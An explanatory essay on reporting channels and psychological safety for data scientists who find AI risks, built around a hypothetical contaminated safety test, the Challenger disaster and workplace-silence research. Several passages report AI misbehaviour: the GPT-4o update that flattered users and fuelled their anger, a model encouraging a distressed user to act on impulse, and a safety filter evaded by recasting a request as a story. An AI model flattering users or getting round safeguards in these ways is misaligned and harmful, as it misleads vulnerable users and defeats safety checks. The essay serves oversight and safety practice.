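# Whistleblowing and speak-up systems for data scientists who see AI risks

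## How a risk concern travels from a data scientist to a decision-maker

A speak-up system is the set of habits, reporting channels and rules through which people in an organisation tell those in charge that something is wrong. Aviation has had such systems since the 1970s, and hospitals adopted them later. AI companies need them because the people who can see a flaw in a model rarely decide whether to release it.

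Data scientists are often the ones who can see a risk in an AI system. O*NET's *Data Scientists*, a US government profile of the occupation, lists among their tasks cleaning raw data, testing and validating models, comparing models on statistical measures, and presenting the results to management. In an AI development team, they share this work with machine-learning engineers, and both groups see the results before anyone prepares them for presentation.

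Data scientists come across contaminated tests, whose questions, or close copies of them, have got into the model's training data, so that a good score partly reflects memory. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025), safety filters did far worse on 145 newly written prompts than on 1,300 prompts from public test sets, which is consistent with contamination but doesn't prove it. Data scientists also find weak safeguards, such as a filter that stops a blunt request but passes the same request when it is presented as part of a story, and unsafe behaviour by the model itself, such as encouraging a distressed user to act on impulse.

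Pressure over the result is harder to document. As he left his post as Meta's chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun told the Financial Times that the published scores of the Llama 4 model "were fudged a little bit". The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* recounts that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. Whoever assembled those scores could have known this before any customer.

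### A contaminated test, three weeks before launch

A hypothetical company is three weeks from launching a chat assistant. A data scientist in a team of nine discovers that prompts from the team's safety test were in the training data. The team had reported that the assistant gives a harmful answer to 0.4% of prompts, but on newly written prompts the rate is 2.1%. The company expects 500,000 conversations a week and designed the test to resemble them, so the estimate of harmful answers rises from 2,000 a week to 10,500.

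The new figure is also uncertain. If the data scientist ran 1,000 fresh prompts and counted 21 harmful answers, sampling error alone means the true rate could be anywhere from about 1.4% to 3.2%, or 7,000 to 16,000 failures a week. Even the low end is more than three times what the team reported.

Six people can see the result. Four levels of management separate the data scientist from the product director, who decides whether to release the assistant.

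A *concern* is a data scientist's good-faith belief, short of certainty, that an AI system or a decision about it could cause harm. Under OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), a reasonable belief that a safety issue needs further attention is enough for good faith, and only people who report what they know to be false or misleading lose protection. Telling someone at work about the problem is *voice*. Knowingly withholding it is *silence*, which people choose for reasons ranging from fear to a sense that speaking is pointless. Someone who never noticed the contamination is not silent in this sense.

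People speak up more easily in a team with *psychological safety*, a shared belief that members can admit errors, ask questions and disagree without being punished or humiliated. Because the belief is shared within a team, one team may have it while another in the same organization does not. A lack of psychological safety is often related to *retaliation*, which is harm done to someone's job, pay, prospects or standing because they raised a concern. Dismissal is the obvious form, but OpenAI also counts a pattern of isolating a person or singling them out for negative treatment.

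*Whistleblowing* is disclosure by a current or former insider of wrongdoing or danger to someone who may be able to act on it, whether inside the organisation, such as a board committee, or outside it, such as a newspaper. The report may be *confidential*, meaning the recipient knows who sent it but keeps the name private, or *anonymous*, meaning nobody knows who sent it. Anonymity would offer little protection in the invented team, because a manager who read an unsigned report about the test could narrow the sender down to six people.

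The path ends with the *risk owner*, the named person with authority to accept a given risk and responsibility for the result. Here that is the product director. Launching at 2.1% might be defensible if the harmful answers are mild and a fix is close. The director would then make a *risk acceptance*, a recorded decision to go ahead despite a known remaining risk. If the director signs based on the 0.4% figure, the company takes on the larger risk without anyone having accepted it.

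Large developers also have a *safety framework*, a published set of rules on which dangerous capabilities they test for and which safeguards they then require. Microsoft's framework, as quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), tracks three categories: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; offensive cyber operations; and advanced autonomy. It also lets employees report concerns about the framework and its implementation, anonymously if they wish. A chat assistant's everyday bad answers would probably fall outside all three categories, so a company relying only on its framework would have no rule to stop this launch.

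### Disagreement, safety concern or misconduct

Suppose a colleague thinks that half of the 21 answers are blunt and not harmful. That is a technical disagreement. Both people want the right number, and evidence settles it, such as a second set of graders or a larger sample. OpenAI asks staff who lose such an argument to consider whether the people deciding had good intentions and sound reasons, and whether there was a real debate. If so, disagreement alone does not mean that something has gone wrong.

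Now suppose everyone agrees on 2.1% and the launch stays on course without the director hearing of it. This is a safety concern, but quite possibly not a breach of law. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), written at the request of the state's governor, points out that a developer can release a model against its own safety protocol, at clear risk, without violating any existing statute. California's Attorney General now takes reports of potentially catastrophic safety problems at AI companies, but 10,500 bad answers a week would hardly qualify. An investigator looking for a culprit might find none, so a review should check whether the right person made the decision with the right facts. OpenAI describes its own review of safety concerns in much this way. Compliance staff consult subject experts, then either conclude that the proper people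 are dealing with the matter or escalate it. The company states that this is not a formal investigation.

If a manager who has seen the new result orders the team to leave the old figure of 0.4% in the launch document, the case becomes misconduct, meaning a breach of law, regulation or company policy. An investigator with no stake in the launch should then secure the documents and interview the people involved. Sending the case back to the team for further discussion would let the manager who gave the order handle it.

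An employee may not be able to tell a safety concern from misconduct. OpenAI lists noncompliance with its Preparedness Framework, its safety framework, as an example of a safety concern, and intentional violation of its AI safety policies as misconduct. A data scientist who finds that a required test never ran cannot tell whether somebody forgot it or cancelled it. The separate category for safety concerns is still an advance, and *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), an assessment by the non-profit AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), lists it among the revised policy's major improvements. But the person who raises a concern should only have to describe what they saw, and the recipient should decide which category it belongs in.

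### From colleague to risk owner

A data scientist normally raises a concern with a colleague, then with their line manager. From there it goes through more senior managers to a launch review, and finally to the risk owner. Most concerns should follow this route. OpenAI prefers it for safety matters, reasoning that judging them takes a lot of context, which the people closest to the work already have.

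A colleague's part is to look for mistakes in the finding, which is worth a day's delay, but longer delays also start at this stage. *The Pitfalls of Project Status Reporting*, in MIT Sloan Management Review, summarises research showing that employees were less likely to report a potential problem when they thought they were responsible for it and when they believed there was time to fix it. Both conditions hold in the invented team, which wrote the test and thinks three weeks is long enough to write another. The six people therefore wait for the rerun, and each can assume that one of the others has already told the manager. Some people never take a concern beyond their immediate colleagues. *Who Speaks for Ethics?* (2025) reports a survey of software practitioners generally, in which 23 of 122 people who had encountered ethical issues in their own software rarely or never gave their views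 to more senior colleagues, and 30 of 121 rarely or never felt able to intervene.

The line manager has to turn a statistical finding into something a non-specialist can act on, often without much help. Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026), in *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, reviewed 161 studies of people who build AI and found that technical staff often lack training in explaining fairness audits and similar results to business managers and compliance staff. The message can weaken as it moves up, even if nobody lies. For example, "The safety test was contaminated and the real failure rate is about five times what we reported" might become "we are rerunning part of the safety evaluation", then "evaluation work continues" one level higher, and the director's summary page might mark safety as green.

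MIT Sloan Management Review cites a study in which 60% of the status reports by 56 experienced software project managers were biased, and the bias was more than twice as likely to make the project look better as to make it look worse. That means more than 40% of all the reports were too favorable. If four managers in a row softened a concern at that rate, independently of one another, at most about one concern in eight would reach the director intact. This estimate is rough, because a status report is not a safety warning and managers in the same chain influence each other, but it is a reason to count the levels of management a concern must pass through.

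Two managers can also hear the same words differently. On the afternoon before the space shuttle Challenger's last launch in January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the booster rockets, told NASA managers by telephone that cold might stop the rubber O-rings from sealing the joints. Judson Lovingood, the deputy shuttle project manager at NASA's Marshall centre, heard a recommendation to delay. His superior, Stanley Reinartz, heard "some questions and issues" that needed looking into. According to testimony to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, Lovingood advised Reinartz to alert the programme manager at the next level up, and Reinartz confirmed that he made the decision not to.

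A launch review brings the evidence together shortly before release. OpenAI's checks, as the company described them in 2025, comprised automated evaluations, hands-on sessions with expert testers, safety evaluations that can block a launch, and a trial with a small share of users. In April of that year, the company ran an update to GPT-4o through these checks. Some expert testers reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but the automated scores and the user trial looked good, and no evaluation measured sycophancy, the tendency to flatter and agree with the user. The decision-makers knew of the testers' concern but gave it less weight than the numbers, and OpenAI launched the update. It then found that the model was validating users' doubts and fuelling their anger, and began withdrawing the update within days. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) called the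 launch the wrong call and committed OpenAI to blocking future launches on qualitative signals even when the metrics look good.

The data scientist in the invented case has a number to support the concern, but it comes from an unplanned rerun and conflicts with a figure that the review has already seen. Across the studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed, staff described evaluating models on timetables set by product teams, and pushback from leadership when this work would delay a launch. These are mostly interview studies, with participants mainly from the United States, so they show that the pressure is common but not how often it decides the outcome. The AI ethics staff interviewed for *Minimum Viable Ethics* (2024) could persuade product teams by appealing to regulatory compliance or product quality, but those arguments did not work for a broader range of concerns. Ten thousand harmful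 answers a week can be presented as a quality defect, but it is harder to present a worry that lonely users will come to depend on the assistant that way.

A concern can also fail in review because the burden of proof shifts to the people who raised it. On the evening before the Challenger launch, Thiokol's engineers recommended against flying below 53 degrees Fahrenheit, the lowest O-ring temperature on any earlier flight. Others on the call asked one of the engineers, Roger Boisjoly, to quantify the danger, and he could not. A NASA official said he was appalled by the recommendation. Thiokol's managers withdrew to confer, one of them told the vice president of engineering, Robert Lund, to put on his management hat, and the company reversed its advice. Lund told the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident that Thiokol had always had to show that its motor was ready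 to fly, but that evening it was trying to prove that the motor would fail. It could not prove this, since earlier boosters had worked despite damaged seals. The equivalent in the invented company would be to demand that the data scientist prove the assistant unsafe, when the contamination has already removed the evidence that it is safe.

The risk owner may never learn that there was a disagreement. Before the Challenger launch, NASA's readiness reviews had four levels, from the contractors up to the associate administrator for space flight. Officials at the top two levels did not know that Thiokol had initially advised against launching, or that a project manager had waived a formal launch constraint on the booster joint for six flights in a row. The commission that investigated the accident judged it highly unlikely that they would have launched if they had known all the facts.

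When a warning does reach decision-makers, how seriously they take it depends partly on who brings it. In experiments cited by MIT Sloan Management Review, people were more likely to ignore someone who brought bad news without an official role for doing so, such as auditor or risk manager. A data scientist four levels down has no such role. The remedy depends on whether the warning failed to arrive or arrived and was discounted. NASA's top officials needed a way to get the engineers' advice without Reinartz's consent, whereas OpenAI's reviewers already had the testers' warning and needed a rule about how much it should count.

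## Finding out why staff stay silent

Thiokol's engineers and OpenAI's testers voiced their doubts. A speak-up system must also deal with the data scientist who finds the 2.1% and tells nobody outside the team. Research on workplace silence offers two main explanations: people fear the consequences of speaking up, or they expect it to change nothing. Some staff simply do not know where to take a concern.

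Some staff stay silent because they expect a polite reply and no action, and others because they think speaking up will make them seem difficult. A company that confuses these causes wastes its effort, for example by promising protection to people who doubt it will act, or faster replies to people who fear for their reputation.

### Fear and futility

Morrison and Milliken, in *Sounds of Silence*, gave the name "organisational silence" to a condition in which employees know about a problem but do not dare to tell their superiors. To explain why a whole workforce goes quiet, they looked at how managers behave. In their account, senior managers dislike bad news, especially from subordinates, because it then seems less accurate and more threatening to their authority. Many also assume that staff are self-interested and that agreement is a sign of a healthy organisation. Such managers ask for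 little feedback and show annoyance when they get it. Employees talk to each other and conclude that speaking up is dangerous or pointless, and managers then mistake their silence for agreement.

Staff can wrongly conclude that speaking up is punished. Suppose someone objects to a plan and soon afterwards misses an expected promotion. Colleagues may connect the two events and spread the story, even if the objection played no part. A manager who has never punished anyone can have a frightened team. Morrison and Milliken expected silence to be worse in organisations with many levels of management, whose leaders rarely deal with junior staff. They had little data to support this theory. They cited an Industry Week survey of 845 line managers, in which 29% of first-level supervisors thought their organisation encouraged people to express opinions openly.

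Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin interviewed 40 full-time employees for *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence* (2003). The employees worked in fields such as finance, consulting and pharmaceuticals, and all were part-time MBA students at one university. Thirty-four had at some point felt unable to tell their bosses about an issue they thought important. Only about half felt generally comfortable speaking to those above them. Nearly a quarter did not, and the rest could speak only to certain people or about certain subjects, usually their own tasks rather than the wider organisation.

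Twelve of the 40 feared that others would see them as a troublemaker, complainer or tattletale, and eleven feared damaging a relationship they relied on. Ten thought that speaking up would make no difference. Nine feared punishment, such as losing their job or a promotion, and eight did not want to upset or embarrass someone else. Many gave more than one reason. The counts are too close for the ranking to be meaningful, but the variety of reasons matters when designing a system, because a rule against dismissing people who raise concerns addresses the fear of punishment and leaves most of the other reasons untouched.

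The fear of being labeled a complainer makes more sense given how the label could harm a career. In a sequence that Milliken and her co-authors called speculative, a person with that reputation loses credibility, colleagues then leave them out of discussions and cooperate less, and their work and then their career suffer. A data scientist depends on other people for data, computing time and explanations of how a pipeline works, so this could happen without any manager deciding to punish them. In the invented team, reporting the contamination also means drawing attention to whoever assembled the training data, probably someone at a nearby desk.

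The 40 interviewees were fairly young and were recalling past events, and 34 of them had stayed silent at least once, which is a low threshold. The interviews are better evidence of why people stay silent than of how often they do. They also support the idea that silence is collective, since 26 of the 34 thought that colleagues knew of the same issue and were also uncomfortable raising it.

### Unspoken rules and senior managers

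People do not always weigh the risks before keeping quiet. *Implicit Voice Theories* (Detert and Edmondson, 2011) reports four studies of the beliefs people take for granted about when speaking up at work is risky or inappropriate. In the first, interviews at a large corporation suggested that such beliefs discourage employees even from making suggestions meant to help the company. A survey then examined whether the beliefs were common elsewhere.

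*Implicit voice theories* (2012), a reader's notes on a paper, lists five beliefs that can keep staff silent. People assume that the boss identifies with whatever they are criticising, that they need solid data or a solution before they speak, that they should not bypass the boss, that they should not embarrass the boss, and that speaking up will have bad consequences for them.

The belief that staff need solid data before speaking up is especially likely to keep data scientists silent. They are trained to check a result before reporting it, but a concern is by definition short of certainty. The data scientist in the invented team could keep rerunning the test until launch day and regard this as diligence. The belief that staff shouldn't bypass the boss discourages them from using any reporting channel that goes around the line manager, because they may know the channel exists and still feel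 that using it is disloyal. These beliefs also make silence hard to study by asking staff directly. Someone who never considered telling the product director will say it was too early or not their place, without mentioning fear.

Managers other than an employee's own also affect whether the employee feels able to speak up. In *Speaking Up to Higher-Ups*, Detert and Treviño (2010) held 89 interviews with employees at several levels of a high-tech multinational. They found that leaders from supervisors to senior managers influenced whether people thought they could speak, some directly and some indirectly. They chose two manufacturing units and two research and development units whose staff had given significantly different answers to the "speak up" questions in a company-wide survey. Psych Safety's summary of the study describes these as matched pairs of a high-scoring and a low-scoring unit.

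Detert and Treviño used "skip-level leader" for anyone two to five levels above an employee. In the invented company, this means every manager above the line manager, including the product director. A company that trains only its line managers to welcome bad news therefore leaves out people whose reactions also matter. How much they matter is less certain. *Leadership in Layers*, a review of research on skip-level leaders, found that most of the studies cannot establish cause and effect. Senior managers in the high-scoring units might have seemed approachable partly because they had less bad news to hear.

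### What AI staff report

*AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) reports an October survey by Movchan Agency in which 82% of AI workers had kept quiet about a safety, capability or accuracy concern in an internal meeting because speaking up felt professionally risky. This is the most dramatic figure about people who build AI, but also one of the weakest. For 54%, it had happened more than once. Their reasons included fear of being blacklisted by the industry (42%) and fear of losing equity (40%), the company shares that make up much of the pay in some AI firms.

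Movchan is a marketing agency, and a startling percentage is good publicity for it. The question's broad wording also helps explain the high figure, since staying silent once is enough to count, whether the doubt was about the accuracy of a demo or about a dangerous model. The question covers only people who kept quiet because speaking up felt risky, not those who thought it was useless, so a company cannot use the result to compare fear with futility. Worried people may also have been more likely to answer, as 72% of respondents said they would support a memorandum to pause AI capability. Before citing the 82% in a board paper, it would be worth asking the agency how many people answered, how it found them and whom it counted as an AI worker.

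*Who Speaks for Ethics?* used a stricter measure of silence and found that 19% of software practitioners who had faced ethical issues rarely or never gave their views to more senior colleagues. Someone who stayed silent once but usually spoke up would count in Movchan's 82% but not in this 19%. Neither survey measured how many serious concerns people never shared with anyone.

Interviews with staff of frontier AI companies, which AIWI reported in 2025, illustrate the third cause of silence. Many of the current and former employees did not know, understand or trust their company's internal reporting system. One knew little about the whistleblowing procedure and felt uncomfortable asking about it. Another expected subtle, indirect consequences for using an official channel, though not dismissal. Of the six companies AIWI examined, only OpenAI had published its whistleblowing policy at the time.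 AIWI campaigns for better protection of AI whistleblowers, and people who agree to talk to it are more likely than their colleagues to have a complaint, so the interviews show that these problems exist but not how widespread they are.

AIWI has also built a survey with Coventry University that could better explain why staff stay silent. It is open to employees of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta, and covers the concerns people could raise, what stops them, how companies evaluate concerns and which channels exist. AIWI was still collecting answers in June 2026 and planned to publish a report. Respondents don't have to name their employer, and AIWI has promised not to rank companies, which removes one reason to make an employer look good or bad.

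Anonymity makes it harder to confirm that a respondent works at one of the six companies, so AIWI recruits through known contacts, asks questions that only insiders could answer, and looks for suspicious patterns in how people complete the form. AIWI promises on its page that it collects no metadata, but also says there that it monitors metadata on survey completion. A wary employee who read both statements might decide not to take part.

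Larger surveys cover people who use AI at work, not those who build it. According to HRreview's *Employees ‘stay silent’ over harmful AI errors at work*, the AI vendor Writer found that 28% of employees had seen AI tools produce dangerously wrong, unethical or biased output. Three in ten did not feel safe reporting such behaviour internally, for fear of retaliation, while 90% of executives believed that employees were comfortable raising concerns about AI. HRreview says all 2,400 respondents were in the UK. Fortune (2026), writing about what appears to be the same survey, reports that they were spread across the US, the UK and Europe and included 1,200 top executives, which would leave about 1,200 other employees.

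The two percentages conflict less than they seem to. If three in ten employees feel unsafe, the executives are right about most of their staff, but the employees they are wrong about are the least likely to correct them.

Leaders' enthusiasm for AI can be enough to keep staff quiet. In a JobAssist survey described in TechRadar's *Workers feel pressure to use AI and show off to bosses*, 34% of workers had avoided giving negative feedback about AI because their leaders were encouraging its use. A vendor paid for the survey, which covered office users. A product team whose director has announced the launch date may feel similar pressure, but the survey didn't test that.

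### What known whistleblowers can and cannot show

In *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, Beri and Baker (2026) studied people who did speak. They drew 30 cases at random from lists of notable whistleblowers compiled by the Government Accountability Project, a US organisation, and Wikipedia, then researched each case using interviews and news reports. The cases date from 1978 to 2020 and span 15 industries, most often intelligence and energy.

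These whistleblowers were mostly well established. Their average age was 45, and at least half had a postgraduate degree. At least 90% were insiders, of whom about 80% were mid-level employees or executives. A data scientist two years out of university would have been unusual among them, and would probably have had less money and reputation to fall back on.

Beri and Baker looked for the doubts that each person who spoke up had to overcome. Many cases had too little evidence to judge whether a given doubt was present. Among those with enough, they found fear of retaliation in 13 of 18, social pressure in 14 of 21 and distrust that anyone would act in 12 of 17, or roughly 70% each. Among the MBA students who had kept quiet, too, distrust that anyone would act was about as common as fear of retaliation.

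The fears were well founded. Between 57% and 67% of the 30 suffered retaliation, most often harassment, and whistleblowing harmed the careers of 43% to 57%. Half made their first report inside the organisation, but at least 83% made their last one to an outsider. Only four sought anonymity, and two of them later lost it. Beri and Baker suspected that the number was low partly because stories with a named hero are more likely to become famous and so appear on the lists, and partly because distress clouded people's judgement.

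Lists of known whistleblowers don't show how often people stay silent. They include people who spoke up and became well known, but usually leave out colleagues who saw the same thing and said nothing. If two industries each had 30 known whistleblowers, their lists would look alike even if 60 people had seen serious wrongdoing in one and 6,000 in the other. Half the witnesses would have stayed silent in the first industry and 99.5% in the second.

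Known cases also cannot show which fear keeps most people quiet. Suppose 70% of those who spoke feared retaliation. If 70% of their silent colleagues did too, that fear may have had little to do with who spoke, but if 95% did, it probably mattered a great deal. A fear that stopped everyone who felt it would not appear among the whistleblowers at all. Beri and Baker knew of this problem and collected what they could about colleagues who had not reported, but the information was too sparse and imprecise to publish.

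The retaliation figures have the opposite bias. They come from lists of notable whistleblowers, which leave out the data scientist whose line manager fixes a contaminated test in an afternoon. The 57% to 67% range is therefore probably far above the risk of retaliation for an ordinary internal report, and a company should not present it to staff as the odds they face.

### A diagnostic procedure

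To understand why its staff stay silent, a company has to question people who noticed a problem and did not report it. It cannot identify them in advance, so it should invite everyone on the teams that build and test its models, along with people who left in the past year, instead of relying on volunteers. It can use a short anonymous survey to estimate how common silence is, and interview a random selection of the same group to find out why.

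The interviewer should be someone outside the reporting line and preferably outside the company. In Milliken and colleagues' study, university researchers promised confidentiality, but two of the 40 people they interviewed still refused to be recorded. Employees will tell less to an interviewer from human resources, who may also sit in on pay decisions. The company should receive only themes combined across teams, because in a team of nine a single quotation can identify its speaker.

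The choice of questions also matters. *Positive Ratings, Hidden Concerns* (2026) describes a field study in which staff at a management consulting firm completed a rating questionnaire and then, in the same session, an AI voice interview on the same themes. In 20% to 41% of 44 first sessions, depending on the cut-off for a favourable rating, a person gave a favourable rating and later voiced a substantive concern.

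These people would have looked content in a survey that used only ratings. Staff were guarded in the interview too. They softened their concerns and avoided blame, to a degree that depended on how legitimate they thought the exercise was. The sample was small and came from one firm, but the findings are a reason to ask staff about their actions before asking how safe they feel.

The survey needs two factual questions: whether the person noticed anything in a model, dataset or test in the past year that could cause harm, and whether they told someone able to act on it. Suppose 80 of a company's 120 data scientists and engineers reply. Thirty had noticed something, and 12 of those told nobody able to act. The rate of silence is 12 out of 30, or 40%. Dividing by all 80 would give 15%, but would include 50 people who had nothing to report.

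The 40 who did not reply add considerable uncertainty. If all of them had noticed something and spoken up, the true rate of silence would be 17%, and if all had noticed something and kept quiet, it would be 74%. Both extremes are unlikely, but the range shows why a low response rate is itself a finding.

The interviews then go through one real incident at a time. The most useful question, taken from Milliken and colleagues' interview guide, is what the person thinks would have happened if they had raised the concern. Before naming any channel, the interviewer should also ask where the person could have gone if their manager had said no. Questions about changed circumstances then help separate causes that people tend to confuse.

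| Question | Fear | Futility | Not knowing the channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| What did you think would happen if you raised it? | I would get a reputation, or get a colleague into trouble | They would thank me and launch anyway | I had no idea who would deal with it |
| Where could you have gone if your manager had said no? | Names a channel and explains why using it is risky | Names a channel and recalls a report that got no answer | Cannot name one |
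| Would you have spoken if nobody could find out who you were? | Yes | No | Only if I knew where to go |
| Would you have spoken if the risk owner had to reply? | Only without my name on it | Yes | Only if I knew how to reach them |
| Would you have spoken if someone had told you where to go? | No | No | Yes |

Many people will give answers from more than one column, and the interviewer should record every cause that applies. People also find it easier to tell a stranger that there was no point in speaking up than to admit they were afraid. If someone says nobody would have listened, but also says they would have spoken up if guaranteed anonymity, fear was probably part of the reason.

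Staff who don't know the reporting channel may also be afraid, like the frontier-company employee who was uncomfortable asking about the procedure. The interviewer can check by asking the person to find the policy on the company's internal site during the interview. If they can't, the company has a problem it can fix in a week. If they find it in a minute but had never looked, the interviewer should ask why.

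To uncover unspoken rules, the interviewer should also ask what the person would have needed before speaking up. If they were waiting for a finished analysis, the company should state that an unfinished one is enough. Asking whose reaction they had in mind shows whether the obstacle is the line manager or someone more senior. The interviewer should also ask how the person knows what would happen if they spoke up, because a colleague's lost promotion, a rumour of one, and the person's own lower rating after an earlier objection call for different responses.

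The example has only 12 silent people. If five were afraid, four saw no point and three did not know about the channel, the company could not tell which cause is most common, but it would know that all three are present. Publicising the channel is the easiest fix, but doing only that would send people to a channel that some of them fear and others expect to be useless.

An interview may also uncover a risk in a model that is about to launch. Before the first interview, the interviewer needs to know who has the authority to act on such a risk. The interviewer should also agree with each interviewee on how to pass on a concern without revealing who raised it. If the interviewer merely files the warning, the interviewee will have good reason to think that speaking up is futile.

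## Running team meetings and reviews so that doubts are voiced

Staff often keep doubts to themselves in their own team's meetings, and a team lead can change how those meetings run without asking anyone's permission. Most of the relevant research is on psychological safety. There is good evidence that people in psychologically safer teams talk more about errors and doubts, but weaker evidence on how to make a team safer. The studies come mainly from factories, hospitals and a drug company, so a lead at an AI company has to judge how well the findings apply.

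### What a psychological safety score predicts

Edmondson (1999), in *Psychological Safety and Learning Behavior in Work Teams*, wrote the questionnaire that most later researchers have used or adapted. At a manufacturing company, 427 people from 51 teams answered it, rating statements such as "It is safe to take a risk on this team". Each team's score was the average of its members' ratings. Such an average is meaningful only if teammates agree with one another more than with people elsewhere in the company, which they did. About 39% of the variation in people's answers lay between teams, compared with 3% for questions about personal motivation.

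Edmondson compared the scores with what she called learning behaviour, which includes asking for help, seeking feedback and talking about errors. Safer teams reported much more of it (a correlation of 0.80). Managers who received each team's work also rated the safer teams higher on learning (0.60) and performance (0.47). Safety accounted for roughly a fifth of the differences in the performance ratings. When Edmondson included both safety and learning behaviour in one statistical model, only learning behaviour still predicted performance. This suggests that feeling safe helps a team when it leads members to check their work.

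Three of the company's teams all produced brochures and other publications for dealers. Their safety scores were 3.9, 5.0 and 5.9 out of 7, and their learning scores rose in the same order. A member of the lowest-scoring team complained that the leader didn't want to know if things were going badly.

Edmondson surveyed everyone only once, so, as she acknowledged, she could not show cause and effect. Doing well may make a team feel safe, or a good leader may produce both. Duke Health's *Psychological Safety Culture Survey Technical Report* (2025) describes a psychological safety scale for hospital staff that correlates moderately to highly with teamwork, burnout, emotional exhaustion and opinions of local leaders. A low score is therefore a sign of trouble, but it doesn't show what is wrong.

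A meta-analysis by Frazier and colleagues (2017), covering 136 samples with more than 22,000 individuals and nearly 5,000 groups, found that psychological safety was correlated with information sharing, learning behaviour and task performance. With so many samples, the link is very unlikely to be a fluke of one company. But most of the original studies were surveys, so the meta-analysis does little to show whether psychological safety causes these outcomes or results from them.

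Google's Project Aristotle is the example technical staff are most likely to know. Between 2012 and 2014, the company studied nearly 200 of its own teams and concluded that how members worked together mattered more than who they were, and that psychological safety mattered most. Chris Engelhardt, who manages data and AI teams at the reinsurer Gen Re, told a conference that he had presented Google's result to his architects, engineers and data scientists because he doubted that a study of furniture makers would persuade them. The result is useful for persuading technical staff, but it is weaker evidence than Edmondson's study because Google published a guide to its conclusions and not the data behind them.

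### What leaders can change

Status affects who feels safe speaking up. Nembhard and Edmondson (2006), in *Making It Safe*, surveyed 1,440 staff in 23 neonatal intensive care units in the United States and Canada. Doctors felt safer than nurses, and nurses felt safer than respiratory therapists. The gap was smaller in units where the doctors in charge showed *leader inclusiveness*, meaning words and deeds that invite and appreciate other people's contributions. Nembhard and Edmondson argued that a leader needs to do both. Staff whom nobody has asked will assume that nobody wants their view, and a poor response to the first comment undoes the invitation.

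Data scientists can be in the same position as the nurses. At a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Human and Organizational Factors in AI Risk Management* (2025), Melissa Valentine of Stanford described a project team whose data scientists worked closely with users but had less authority than their colleagues. She said they had to compromise on analytical practices they thought important.

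The nurses and therapists who rated the doctors' inclusiveness also rated their own psychological safety, so someone generally content with the job might have given high marks for both. *Leader behaviors to improve teamwork during interprofessional rounds in the NICU* (Traylor, Bell and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by using trained observers, who watched 931 bedside rounds in one American hospital and scored how often leaders shared information, invited input and kept up a good rapport. In 115 surveys of staff who had just taken part, the leaders' behaviour explained about 4% of the differences in psychological safety and slightly less of the differences in how much people said they spoke up.

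The effect is small, but it conflicts with the older study less than it seems to. In Nembhard and Edmondson's data, a unit's inclusiveness explained about 8% of the differences between individuals. The newer study measured safety with only two questions, whose answers agreed poorly, which tends to hide a real effect. It also scored a single round, whereas people judge a boss on months of experience. A lead who invites input at one meeting should expect little change that day.

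### A randomised trial with managers

Castro, Englmaier and Guadalupe (2022), in *Fostering Psychological Safety in Teams*, tested whether managers can raise psychological safety. In September 2021, they randomly assigned 684 teams at Sandoz, then the generic-drugs division of Novartis, to three groups. Managers in one group received a one-page guide urging them to hold regular one-to-one meetings and ask about each person's needs and aspirations. Managers in the second received a guide to using the same meetings to remove obstacles to people's work. Managers in the control group learned only that a study of meeting habits was under way. The company sent the first two groups three reminders over the following weeks.

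The researchers then used the company's regular survey, in which staff rated from 0 to 100 how safe they felt sharing feedback with colleagues and how much their team valued different perspectives. According to the fullest account, by Fernández Castro (2025) in *Managing Culture*, 544 teams with 4,349 employees supplied usable data. Teams whose managers had the guide on needs ended 1.7 points above the control group, which averaged 83. That is a small gain, 14% of a standard deviation, but it took only a page and a few emails. Teams whose managers had the guide on tasks gained 0.8 points, which could be due to chance.

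The trial doesn't establish that talking about needs works better than talking about tasks, because the difference between those two groups could be due to chance. Calendar records for 144 teams show that managers with the guide on needs held about 28% more one-to-one meetings than managers in the control group. Their staff did not report clearly more conversation about personal matters, so the extra time with the manager may have mattered more than the subject.

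The guide on needs added 4.9 points among the third of teams that had felt least safe at the start. The guide on tasks added 2.9 points in the middle third, and neither helped the top third, where scores already exceeded 90. Teams with junior managers gained about 3 points from the guide on needs, while those with senior managers gained almost nothing. Fernández Castro treats these comparisons as exploratory, but they suggest starting with junior managers and low-scoring teams.

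The trial's main limit is that people said they felt safer, but nobody counted whether they reported problems they would otherwise have kept to themselves. The follow-up was also short, because Sandoz ended the comparison when it began spreading the findings throughout the company in January 2022. The same researchers had earlier found that psychological safety and the relationship with one's manager were key to whether employees felt able to raise ethical concerns, according to the summary of *Proven Tactics for Improving Teams’ Psychological Safety*. The trial did not test whether its small gain was enough to make employees feel more able to raise such concerns.

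In another experiment in Fernández Castro's dissertation, a large Ugandan bank gave public awards to its most supportive employees in a random half of 78 branches. Two months later, staff in the award branches were 21% more likely to offer expert advice to colleagues. The effect disappeared when the bank told people that their participation would stay private, and it was largest when senior management would know. The awards were for helping, which is easier to welcome than dissent, but the result gives team leads a reason to thank people in front of the team for raising doubts.

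### Whether a team can feel too safe

Some managers worry that people will stop trying if they have nothing to fear. Edmondson noted that learning behaviour takes time with no guaranteed result and may reduce efficiency on routine, repetitive tasks. Eldor, Hodor and Cappelli found in *The Limits of Psychological Safety* (2023) that performance of standard tasks improved as psychological safety rose from low to moderate, then declined when it was very high. The decline was weaker where team members held one another accountable for results.

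The studies on the other side measure something broader. Edmondson's outside managers judged how well a team served the people who received its work, and Frazier and colleagues found a positive link with performance on average. The two sets of findings are compatible, because an average link can be positive even if it reverses at the top of the scale. The kind of work explains the difference. Running the same regression test every week is routine, but deciding whether a new model is safe to release is closer to product development, where Edmondson expected learning behaviour to help most.

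Psychological safety can also make it easier to propose something dishonest, and this danger matters more for launches. In *Thick as Thieves* (2011), Pearsall and Ellis found that student teams inclined to judge an act by its results were more likely to cheat when their psychological safety was high. A launch team that feels safe saying a test is contaminated may also feel safe suggesting that they keep the old figure anyway. The lead therefore has to set a standard for honest reporting as well as a friendly tone.

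### Five practices for a team lead

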